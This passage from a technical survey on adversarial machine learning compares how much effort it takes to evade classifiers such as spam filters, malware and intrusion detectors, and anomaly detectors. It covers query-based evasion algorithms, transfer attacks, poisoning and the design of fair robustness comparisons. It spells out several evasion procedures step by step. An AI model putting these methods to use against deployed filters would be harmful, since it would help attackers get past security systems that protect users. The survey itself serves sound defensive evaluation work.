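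For example, suppose *p* is 0.995 and a file gets 98% of the vote when it needs 50%. The result is safe as long as 1 − 0.995*ʳ* is no more than 0.48, which holds for up to 130 edits. The proof also covers deletions by the attacker.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues used the method with MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program. The smoothed model classified 91% of test files correctly with a guarantee against any 128 single-byte edits. Padding attacks can make far larger changes, since they may add several times the original amount of code. Like Cohen and colleagues' certificates, the guarantee holds with high probability and covers only the smoothed classifier. A smoothed classifier could also be built from a hidden Markov model. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) pursues similar guarantees for text classifiers.

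### Recent comparisons

There is little recent evidence on how much effort it takes to evade hidden Markov models. The closest comparison from 2026 tests a simpler relative, the first-order Markov chain, which has no hidden states. In *WADE*, Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda (2026) recorded the order in which 67 web programs called their functions. They trained a Markov chain and an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along the sequence, on the same data. The LSTM detected every attack and raised false alarms on 0.42% of normal runs, while the Markov chain detected 7.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 17% of normal runs.

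Evading the Markov chain took zero effort for the attacks it missed, because they needed no disguise. The LSTM's score of 100% is little evidence of how much effort it would take to evade, since none of the attacks tried to evade it. Campestrini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who used only familiar transitions might get past their detector. Sixty of the 67 programs were variants that a language model had written from six originals, so the test was less varied than one with 67 unrelated programs.

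Other recent work counts the events an attacker adds to a computer's activity log. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tested SHIELD, a detector based on a large language model, by inserting between 1,000 and 4,000 fake events into one dataset. With 4,000, SHIELD correctly identified 14 attack entities, down from 15, and raised 3 false alarms, up from 0. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that detection remained stable on the same dataset under a published mimicry method. That method predates both detectors, so an attack designed for either of them might need fewer events.

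## How much must an attacker learn about the classifier first?

Most of the distances and edit counts above assume an attacker who already knows the classifier. A spammer trying to get past a webmail provider's filter doesn't know its weights, but can open an account there, send it test messages and see which ones arrive. Each test message is a query. Blaine Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that making many queries takes resources and arouses suspicion, so attackers spread them over many accounts or send them slowly. The effort of black-box evasion therefore includes both the number of queries used in the search and the size of the change that the search finds.

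### Minimal adversarial cost

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this search into a mathematical problem. The attacker has an ideal input *xᵃ*, such as the spam message that would sell best, but the classifier rejects it. The cost of using a different input *x* is

*a*(*x*) = Σ*ᵢ* *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢᵃ*|,

where *aᵢ* is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. Deleting the product's name, for example, would cost a spammer more than deleting most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts. If every *aᵢ* is 1, it equals the ℓ1 size of the minimal perturbation.

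In Lowd and Meek's setup, the attacker knows the features, has one accepted example and one rejected example, and can submit any input to learn whether the classifier accepts it. The attacker tries to find an accepted input whose cost is within a chosen factor of the minimum, which later papers call near-optimal evasion. Lowd and Meek count a family of classifiers as efficiently evadable if the number of queries grows polynomially, that is, no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of the classifier's description.

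Some classifiers can't be evaded efficiently. Suppose a classifier has 50 yes-or-no features and accepts only two inputs, and the attacker starts out knowing only the less useful one. Each rejected query rules out just one input, so the attacker may have to try almost all of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible inputs to find the other.

### Linear classifiers

When a linear classifier has continuous features, the cheapest evasion changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. The attacker can find this feature as follows:

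1. Start with the rejected example and change its features one at a time to match the accepted example. When the answer changes, the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Bisect along that feature to find a point almost on the boundary, then move one unit away from the boundary.
3. From there, measure how far each other feature must move before the answer changes. A feature with twice the weight needs half the distance.
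4. Go back to the ideal input and bisect along the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost.

In the earlier linear example, with weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 20, the easiest change was to lower the second feature by 5. If the second feature takes twice as much effort per unit to change as the first, it is easier to lower the first by 6.67, which takes 6.67 units of effort instead of 10.

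Bisection gives only approximate distances, so the final cost can be up to 1 + ε times the minimum, where ε is the permitted error, not a perturbation budget. The attacker can make ε as small as they like, and halving it adds only about one query to each bisection.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, don't allow this kind of measurement. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a feature can affect the answer is NP-complete. If all changes count equally, though, an attacker can still use polynomially many queries to find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with the accepted example and treats each difference from the ideal message as a change. They then undo any single change, or replace any two changes with one new change, if the classifier still accepts the result.

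For example, suppose the spam score must fall by 12 and the attacker has a list of five changes that each lower it by 2.6. Two other changes would each lower it by 6. Either of these can replace two changes on the list, which together lower the score by only 5.2. After both replacements, the attacker can drop the remaining original change, leaving a list of two. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can always shorten the list this way while it is more than twice as long as the shortest possible one.

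They tested the method on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (also known as logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. Both filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could add or remove words from one of three lists, and they ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and list.

| Word list | Filter | Words changed (median) | Queries (median) | Queries (maximum) |
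|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

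The median attack changed 11% to 17% more words than the minimum needed, and no attack exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. Attackers can make fewer queries if they change more words. An attacker who used the common words instead of the full dictionary needed about a tenth of the queries, but had to change 34 words instead of 23 to evade the naive Bayes filter.

The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes and fewer queries to evade, which Lowd and Meek attribute to its having more large weights. But the figures in the table leave out runs in which the attack failed to start because the attacker never found a first feature that mattered. This happened more often against the maximum entropy filter (27.6% of runs) than against naive Bayes (16.3%).

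A spammer would have trouble hiding 261,000 test messages. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and say that knowledge of spam can reduce the number considerably.

### Convex regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier's accepted and rejected regions are both convex. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that an attacker needs only one of the regions to be convex to evade a classifier efficiently under ℓ1 cost.

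Suppose the rejected region is convex. The inputs with an ℓ1 cost of at most *C* form a diamond-shaped body around the ideal input. With *D* features, this body has 2*D* corners, each of which differs from the ideal input in a single feature. If the classifier rejects every corner, then by convexity it also rejects everything between them, so the minimal adversarial cost is more than *C*. If it accepts a corner, the minimum is at most *C*. The attacker can therefore narrow down the minimum by bisecting on *C* and testing the corners at each step. Once the classifier accepts one corner, the attacker can drop every direction the classifier has rejected at that cost, because the classifier must also reject smaller changes in those directions.

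If the bisection takes *L* steps, this search needs at most 2*DL* queries. An improved version takes about √*L* bisection steps along one direction before checking the others, which reduces the total to the order of *L* + √*L* × *D*. With *D* = 1,000 features and a minimum known to within a factor of 16, finding the minimum to within 1% takes nine steps, so the simple search needs at most 18,000 queries and the improved one about 14,000. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000.

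The search is harder when the accepted region is the convex one, because the diamond can touch it between corners. Nelson and colleagues instead use a random walk to sample points from the accepted region. If none is close enough to the attacker's original input, they cut the region through the middle of the sample and keep the part that could contain closer points. Each cut usually removes at least a third of the volume. The number of queries grows roughly as *D*⁵, which is polynomial but hardly practical, since *D*⁵ is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features.

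This figure applies to an attacker who knows only that the region is convex. An attacker who knows that the classifier is a centroid detector needs far fewer queries. A ball in *D* dimensions is determined by *D* + 1 suitable points on its surface, and the attacker can find each one by bisecting outwards from the accepted example. At 20 queries per point, 1,000 features would take about 20,000 queries.

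The results also depend on how the attacker measures distance:

| Distance | Rejected region convex | Accepted region convex |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Polynomial | Polynomial, by random sampling |
| ℓ2 | Exponential for any fixed factor | Polynomial, by random sampling |
| ℓ∞ | Exponential for any factor below 2 | Polynomial, by random sampling |

The corner search fails for ℓ2 because the diamond is a poor approximation of a ball. If the classifier rejects every single-pixel change of size 28 to a 784-pixel image, the attacker learns only that no accepted input lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1. Checking more directions doesn't solve the problem, because by Nelson and colleagues' bound, getting within a factor of 2 of the minimum distance could take at least 7 × 10⁴⁸ queries with 784 features. This bound is for the worst case over all convex rejected regions. If the classifier is linear, the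 attacker can learn the weights and calculate the ℓ2 distance from them.

Evasion can take far fewer queries than learning the boundary because the attacker needs only one accepted input that takes little effort to make. Many boundaries may fit the classifier's answers so far, but the attacker can stop if the same input is near-optimal for all of them. Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region takes exponentially many queries because the attacker must learn every part of it.

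Besides linear classifiers and centroid detectors, the condition covers some detectors based on principal component analysis, and detectors that accept an input when its probability density is above a threshold, provided the density has a single, suitably shaped peak. K-means detectors, tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour rules, neural networks and machines with a Gaussian kernel generally have no convex region. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues leave open whether kernel machines can be evaded efficiently, but suggest that an attacker might reconstruct a machine with few support vectors by finding those vectors.

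In practice, the attacker may not know the features, a point in feature space may not correspond to any real email, and the classifier may be retrained during the search. But some classifiers return more than a yes or no. If a linear classifier returns its score, *D* + 1 queries are enough to calculate all its weights.

### Searching with answers alone

For families without a convex region, attackers use methods that often work but don't guarantee a result close to the minimum. One kind, the decision-based attack, uses only the classifier's answers. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced a widely used one, and *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes its main steps. The attack adds random noise to the input until the answer changes, then bisects between the noisy and original inputs to find a point on the boundary. It estimates which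 way the boundary faces at that point, takes a step in that direction, and bisects back towards the original. Repeating these last three steps brings the point closer to the original.

Most of the queries go into estimating the direction. The attack tries many small random steps, or probes, from the boundary point, checks which side each one lands on, and averages the steps after reversing those that land on one side. In a 784-pixel image with a locally flat boundary, 100 probes typically give a direction about 74 degrees from the true one. With 784 probes the error is about 51 degrees, and with 10,000 it is about 19. Even a poor estimate helps, so the attack can make progress with few probes per round. Ten rounds with 100 probes and 10 bisection steps each would take 1,100 queries for a single image.

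Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that HopSkipJump needed significantly fewer queries than several earlier decision-based attacks. *Back in Black* notes that HopSkipJump also did better than two of these, Boundary Attack and Opt Attack, against defended digit classifiers with the same number of queries.

The attack can be run on any family with numerical features, but the number of queries needed on one family is a poor guide to the number needed on another. In a tree ensemble, for example, each flat piece of the boundary is perpendicular to the axis of one feature. Probes around a point on that piece reveal only that feature, even if a smaller change to a different one would also cause an error. A query count is also hard to interpret without the distance reached, because the attacker can stop early and accept a larger change.

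### Transfer between classifier families

An attacker can save queries by altering inputs to fool a substitute model and relying on them to fool the target too. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression model, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour rule, altered images to fool each one, and tried those images on the others.

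The decision tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying between 47.2% and 89.3% of the altered images, depending on which model they were made to fool. The neural network was the hardest, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38.3%. Images made to fool logistic regression also fooled the support vector machine 91.4% of the time and the decision tree 87.4% of the time. A majority vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.1% of the altered images.

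The attacks behind these figures changed images by an average of 11.5%, measured by ℓ1, to fool the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine, but by only 1.05% to fool the tree. The images made for the tree may have transferred badly because they were changed so little.

Papernot and colleagues also counted the queries needed to build a substitute for an unknown target. They first trained a substitute on 100 images labelled by the target. In each round, they altered a copy of every image in a direction that the substitute was sensitive to, used the target to label the altered copies, and retrained the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the training set, so three rounds take 800 queries and ten take 102,400. Adding only 400 images per round after the third reduces the total for ten rounds to 3,600.

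With this lower-effort method, a neural network substitute agreed with the target on 77% to 83% of test images when the target was a network, logistic regression, a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour rule, but on only 49% when it was a decision tree. The tree was therefore the hardest model to copy, yet images made for other models caused it to err most often, so an attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of the whole boundary to cause errors.

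Papernot and colleagues then attacked a digit classifier that they had trained on Amazon's machine learning service, without using any knowledge of what type of model it was. After 800 queries, images made to fool a logistic regression substitute also fooled the Amazon classifier 96.2% of the time, and images made to fool a neural network substitute did so 87.4% of the time. After 6,400 queries, both rates were between 96% and 97%. The Amazon classifier was a logistic regression model, which may explain why the logistic regression substitute worked better at 800 queries. A similar attack fooled a classifier on a Google service 88.9% of the time after 800 queries.

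The 800 queries were enough to attack 10,000 images, or less than a tenth of a query per image, whereas a decision-based attack has to search again for each image. But the attacker had to move further from the original images, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its full range.

### Transfer of inserted points

Poisoning attacks can transfer too. Bhargava took the points inserted to make one anomaly detector accept a target and trained the other two detectors on them. Each of the nine groups of attacks had ten targets, so the totals below are out of 90.

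| Points made for | Tested on | Targets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | Local outlier factor | 76 |
| DBSCAN | One-class support vector machine | 8 |
| Local outlier factor | DBSCAN | 4 |
| Local outlier factor | One-class support vector machine | 19 |
| One-class support vector machine | Local outlier factor | 39 |
| One-class support vector machine | DBSCAN | 7 |

Bhargava concludes that the points don't transfer, except from DBSCAN to local outlier factor. That conclusion is too strong, because points made for the support vector machine also worked on local outlier factor for 39 targets, including all ten targets in one group.

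The number of points explains part of the pattern. An attack on DBSCAN inserts many points close to the target, which also creates the dense neighbourhood that local outlier factor checks for. Attacks on the other two detectors use too few points to form the bridge needed to fool DBSCAN. But the points inserted to attack DBSCAN rarely fooled the support vector machine, even though there were far more of them than an attack on it normally needs, so their position also matters.

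### Transfer between intrusion detectors

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested whether adversarial attacks transfer between network intrusion detectors. Alatawi used eight methods to alter records of attacks to fool one neural network, the surrogate, and then tried the altered records on fifteen detectors, including the surrogate.

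The published detection rates mix altered and unaltered attacks. Separating them using the number of records of each kind gives these approximate figures for seven of the detectors:

| Detector | Unaltered attacks missed | Altered attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 2% | 25% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 9% | 32% |
| Logistic regression | 22% | 45% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3% | 52% |
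| Random forest | 3% | 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 57% | 72% |
| Surrogate neural network | 8% | 82% |

Across all fifteen detectors, the average for altered attacks is about 56%. Alatawi's detailed results give the same average, although the abstract gives 41%.

Detectors from the same family as the surrogate were not easier to fool. The other neural network missed 32% of the altered attacks, while the random forest missed 71%. The miss rates of the two boosted-tree detectors also differed by a factor of two. Linear discriminant analysis missed 72%, but mainly because it already missed most unaltered attacks, so that figure is weak evidence about transfer.

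Success also depended on the attack. Three methods, including DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors, while HopSkipJump averaged 53%. HopSkipJump's lower rate could be because it stops just across the surrogate's boundary and so may not cross another detector's, although DeepFool also stops close to the boundary and transferred well.

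Alatawi reports success rates but not the number of queries HopSkipJump used, so the study doesn't establish how many queries each family would take. The attack also altered numerical summaries of the traffic, not the packets themselves, and a real attacker might be unable to produce traffic with the altered values.

Bhargava suggests combining different kinds of detector so that an attack on one fails on the others. In Alatawi's evasion results, however, three ways of combining nine detectors, mostly tree-based but including the surrogate, missed between 52% and 60% of the altered attacks. LightGBM, one of the nine, missed only about 25% on its own.

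## What must be held equal for a comparison to be fair?

Alatawi tested fifteen detectors on records altered to fool one of them, a network, which missed 82% of them. Because the records targeted that network, the test was harder for it than for the other detectors, so its high miss rate doesn't show that it takes less effort to fool. The attack is one of several things that must match before a difference in measured effort can be attributed to the classifier family.

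### Data, features and scale

The more robust of two classifier families on one dataset can be the less robust on another, so a fair comparison tests both on the same data. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked random forests and boosted trees with Square Attack, a random search that keeps any change that makes an error more likely. Their score, the Robustness Index, is the average accuracy as the perturbation budget rises from zero to a chosen maximum. On phishing web addresses, the forest scored 0.793 and the boosted trees 0.362. On UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset, the forest scored 0.184 and the boosted trees 0.299. If one study had tested only forests on the web addresses and another only boosted trees on the traffic, the forests would have looked far more robust (0.793 against 0.299), whereas swapping the datasets would have favored the boosted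 trees (0.362 against 0.184).

The data also limit how robust any classifier can be. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance between the closest images with different labels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. An image halfway between the two closest traffic signs is 0.035 from each, and any label the classifier gives it counts as an error for at least one of them. Allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel is therefore a reasonable test on MNIST, but no classifier could pass it for all the traffic signs.

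The classifiers must also be given the same features, and the attacker must be able to change the same ones. A detector that relies mainly on features the attacker can't change, as Zaro's trees may have done, will look robust whatever its decision rule.

The size of the change a budget allows depends on how the features are scaled. Rajhans and Khawarev divide each feature by its standard deviation, so their largest budget, 0.3, allows a change of 0.3 standard deviations. Other studies scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. For a feature that ranges from 0 to 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 15 under the first scaling and 300 under the second.

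Feature scaling also affects some kinds of classifier more than others. A decision tree learns the same rule whether a feature is in metres or millimetres, because it uses only the order of the values. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a Gaussian-kernel machine may learn a different rule when the unit changes. It is probably fairest to rescale the inputs to suit each classifier, but measure the attacker's changes on one common scale.

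### Distance

Suppose two linear classifiers score the same input. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on each of 100 features and gives a score of 10. Classifier B puts a weight of 1 on a single feature and gives a score of 0.5. The input's distance from each classifier's decision boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights.

| Distance | A | B | Harder to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
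| ℓ1 | 10 / 1 = 10 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | A |
| ℓ2 | 10 / 10 = 1 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | A |
| ℓ∞ | 10 / 100 = 0.1 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | B |

The ranking flips because an attacker who lowers all 100 of A's features by 0.1 moves the input a distance of 0.1 under ℓ∞ but 1 under ℓ2.

The ranking can flip for other inputs too. Risse and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, switching from one of these distances to another multiplies the size of every minimal perturbation by the same factor. The factor from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so the ranking flips whenever A's ℓ2 distance is larger than B's but less than ten times as large.

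The ranking of trained networks can depend on the distance used to measure attacks. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks came first under ℓ∞ and between 13th and 16th under the other three. One trained to resist ℓ1 attacks was in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞. The choice of distance should depend on what attackers can do. For example, faint noise over a whole picture is small in ℓ∞, while a sticker on a road sign is small in ℓ0.

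### Operating point and accuracy without attack

Anomaly detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. For example, if two centroid detectors differ only in their thresholds, 2 and 2.5, an attack at distance 3 from the centroid must move by 1 to evade the first and by 0.5 to evade the second. The first seems twice as robust, but it also flags more normal inputs. BAE Systems' comparison on colours lacks this control.

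In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio and colleagues compare the rates at which a system admits impostors with and without an attack at the same rate of genuine acceptance, because a stricter threshold would keep out more impostors of every kind but also turn away more genuine users. They simulated an identity check that combines a face match with a fingerprint match. At a threshold that admitted 90% of genuine users, the system admitted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the user's face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

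Accuracy without attack matters because it takes no effort to make a classifier err on an input it already gets wrong. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that the area under a curve of accuracy against budget depends on where the curve starts, so it can't fairly compare models with different initial accuracy. In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests on phishing addresses, a small neural network was right 85.7% of the time without attack and the boosted trees 98.1%, so the network would have scored only 0.857 even if no attack could affect it.

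Leaving out the misclassified inputs creates a different problem, because it can make a useless classifier look robust. A filter that labels every message as spam classifies all the spam correctly, and no change to a message can make it err on spam, so its minimal perturbation on those inputs is infinite. Comparisons are easiest to interpret when the classifiers have similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. Otherwise, researchers should report each classifier's accuracy alongside the effort needed to make it err.

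### Attacker knowledge and attack strength

Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and type of decision rule, the learned parameters, and any answers the classifier returns. A comparison should keep all five the same for every classifier, since "black-box" alone may describe an attacker who sees scores or one who sees only labels.

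Rajhans and Khawarev attacked the network using its gradients but attacked the trees only through their outputs, reasoning that white-box attacks are stronger wherever they are possible. On phishing addresses, the strongest attack on each lowered the network's index to 0.610 and the boosted trees' to 0.362. These figures don't show that the network is harder to fool, because the attacks differed and the network was tested on the full test set while the trees were tested on 300 examples.

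Attackers with equal knowledge of the classifiers can use different algorithms. Using a gradient search on both trees and networks would make the trees look invulnerable, so it is fairer to use the best available attack on each family. Even then, one attack may come much closer than the other to the true minimum effort needed to cause an error.

Researchers sometimes try to equalise the strength of attacks by counting queries. Scionis and colleagues count every forward or backward pass through the network and set a fixed total for each combination of attacks. AutoAttack, by contrast, used from 192 to 6,691 queries under ℓ∞, depending on the network. But an equal number of queries doesn't guarantee equal strength. Square Attack did far more damage to the boosted trees with 150 queries than an attack that estimates gradients did with 980 at each budget.

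Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them found. On CIFAR-10, an attack called APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Two teams that both report using APGD may therefore get very different figures for the same classifier.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save time when testing whether a new defence beats an established one. If the new defence's accuracy after 4,000 queries is below the old one's after 12,000 at every budget, the researcher can reject it, because more queries can only lower its curve. The rule is sound as long as the 12,000-query attack is the agreed standard. A rejection doesn't prove that the old defence is more robust, since both curves are only upper bounds.

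### Target points, training data and settings

Average efforts are comparable only if they cover the same inputs. A classifier tested on easy targets will seem fragile, as HMMPayl did when BAE Systems used payloads made mostly of two repeated bytes.

The best set of inputs is usually the one that every model classifies correctly, because making a model err on an input it already misclassifies takes no effort. Yadav and colleagues compared their models on 388 such images from Fashion-MNIST. But images that every model gets right are probably easier than average, so the results may not hold for harder ones. Adding a single inaccurate model to the comparison also shrinks the set for all the others.

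For poisoning, the training sets must be the same size, and even then the ranking may hold only at that size. Before any allowance for normal points, the examples of Bhargava's formulas gave 60 insertions for DBSCAN and 14 for a one-class support vector machine with 700 training points. With 10,000 points and the same settings, DBSCAN still takes 60 but the support vector machine takes 200. Because the ranking can reverse like this, a fair test uses several sizes.

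Researchers also need to choose every classifier's settings by the same rule. When Biggio and colleagues poisoned a one-class support vector machine, the narrow kernel broke down before the wide one. Ordinary tuning would have picked the narrow kernel, because it performed slightly better without an attack. If a researcher tunes one family of classifiers for accuracy and another for robustness, the difference in their results will partly reflect the tuning rules.

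### Security evaluation curves

Even when all these conditions hold, a comparison produces a set of effort values for each classifier. Biggio and colleagues present them as a security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack. Attack strength can be the number of words changed or the share of poisoned training points. When it is the perturbation budget, the curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed curves of this kind so that researchers would not have to pick a single budget in advance.

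In Biggio and colleagues' main example, a designer must choose a spam filter. The candidates are a linear support vector machine and logistic regression, each using 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as yes-or-no features. The researchers trained all eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000.

The simulated spammer knows the filter's weights and may add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each message. The best attack on a linear filter is easy to compute. The spammer goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, and makes every change that lowers the spam score until it reaches the limit. No attack on these features can lower the score further within that limit, so the curves don't depend on how well the researchers searched for attacks.

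The performance measure is the area under the curve of spam caught against legitimate mail blocked, counting only thresholds that block at most 10% of legitimate mail. This avoids choosing a single threshold.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally, and the designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and each reached zero after 30 to 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every number of changes, so the designer can choose it without knowing how many words spammers will change. But it was only one of four logistic regression filters, so the result supports choosing that filter and gives little evidence about how the two families compare in general.

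The robustness curves of two classifiers often cross, and which classifier is more robust then depends on the attacker's budget. Risse and colleagues tested networks with the same architecture but different training methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives their robust accuracy under ℓ∞ when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 1, 4 or 8 steps out of 255.

| Training method | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
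|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a worst-case bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus attacked images | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins under two distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Training on attacked images ranks first at the smallest budget and last at the largest, even though all three budgets are within the usual range for this dataset. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 budget varied.

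Testing a few more budgets doesn't remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier leads at every budget in the first list and the other at every budget in the second. Developers can also easily tune a classifier to a single budget. Two of the networks they examined, both trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, lost accuracy at a different rate from about that point on. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past the tested distance.

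### Reducing a curve to one number

Readers often want one figure per classifier all the same. The Robustness Index is

RI = (1/ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max,

where Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε. An input with minimal perturbation *d* adds *d* to the area under the accuracy curve, or ε_max if *d* is larger. With exact distances, the index is therefore the average minimal perturbation, with each value capped at ε_max, divided by ε_max. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change count as zero.

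A small example shows how much the choice of summary matters. Two classifiers, P and Q, have these minimal perturbations on five inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

| Summary | P | Q | Harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 1.5 | 60% | 100% | Q |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 5 | 60% | 20% | P |
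| Robustness Index with ε_max = 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Q |
| Robustness Index with ε_max = 10 | 0.50 | 0.36 | P |
| Median minimal perturbation | 6 | 3 | P |
| Inputs that take more effort | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Q |

Rajhans and Khawarev warn that index values are comparable only when ε_max is the same. The example shows that agreeing on ε_max isn't enough, because the classifiers' ranking can depend on the value chosen.

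Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing ε_max by extending the area under the curve until every network's accuracy has reached zero. They then divide it by the area for a hypothetical defence that matches the best network on each image. The divisor is the same for every network, so the ranking depends only on average minimal perturbation. A few images that need very large perturbations to be misclassified can raise that average a lot, and the average doesn't show whether a network does well at small budgets or large ones. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

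The median is less sensitive to extreme values, but it doesn't reflect how easy the easiest inputs are. P's median is 6, even though two of its five inputs need a change of only 1.

Yadav and colleagues compare models input by input instead. For each image, they divide the minimal perturbation for one model by that for another, then plot the distribution of the ratios. For P and Q the ratios are 0.5, 0.25, 0.86, 3.5 and 3.33. The median is 0.86, so P takes slightly less effort to fool on the middle input, even though its median distance is twice Q's. The full distribution shows that P is far harder to fool on two inputs, which none of the single figures shows.

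Distances of 0.002 and 0.001 give the same ratio as 20 and 10, so one model can beat another by a wide ratio even when both are trivial to fool. Ratios may also fail to rank three or more models. If three classifiers have distances of (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three inputs, the first beats the second on two inputs, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

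### Several kinds of attack

All these summaries assume one kind of change measured in one unit. A spam filter may face added words, misspellings and text hidden in images, which have no common unit. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) proposes comparing the damage instead. The institute is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US government funds. It defines robustness as

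R(*A*, *X*, *M*) = U(*A*, *M*(*X*)) / U(*A*, *X*),

where *A* is the algorithm, *X* the data, *M* a way of manipulating the data, and U any measure of usefulness, such as accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 76%, the ratio is 0.8. Comparing *k* algorithms against *m* manipulations takes *k* × *m* experiments, so 3 algorithms and 20 manipulations take 60.

The ratio can favour a poor classifier. One whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9 and beats the one that falls from 95% to 76%, although it is less accurate both with and without the manipulation. The Software Engineering Institute also gives a formula that avoids this. If *q* is the probability that an input has been manipulated, the expected utility is

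*q* × U(*A*, *M*(*X*)) + (1 − *q*) × U(*A*, *X*).

Suppose a defence lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90% and raises accuracy under manipulation from 50% to 70%. It is worth having if more than a fifth of the inputs are manipulated. Operators rarely know that share, so the institute suggests repeating the calculation for a range of values.

Naming the most robust algorithm overall requires combining the *m* ratios. The institute suggests a plain average, or a weighted one if some manipulations are more important or more likely. Even a plain average depends on how the researcher divides up the list of manipulations. Suppose filter F scores 0.9 against added words and 0.5 against misspellings, while filter G scores 0.6 and 0.7. F leads on average, 0.70 to 0.65. If the researcher instead lists swapped letters and digits in place of letters as two separate kinds of misspelling, with the same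 scores for each, G leads by 0.67 to 0.63, even though neither the filters nor the spammers have changed.

Weighting by likelihood is better justified, but spammers choose their methods according to what works. Those facing F would use misspellings and those facing G would add words, so no single set of weights fits both. Taking each filter's worst score accounts for this and isn't affected by duplicates on the list. By that rule G wins, 0.6 to 0.5. But it treats every manipulation as equally easy for the attacker, and adding one new manipulation to the list can reverse the result.

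The weights don't affect which algorithm ranks first when one scores higher against every manipulation. Otherwise, the researcher can report the weight at which the ranking changes. F leads only if added words get more than 40% of the weight, and an operator who knows what kind of spam arrives can judge whether added words should get that much.

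## When does high measured effort only show that the attack was weak?

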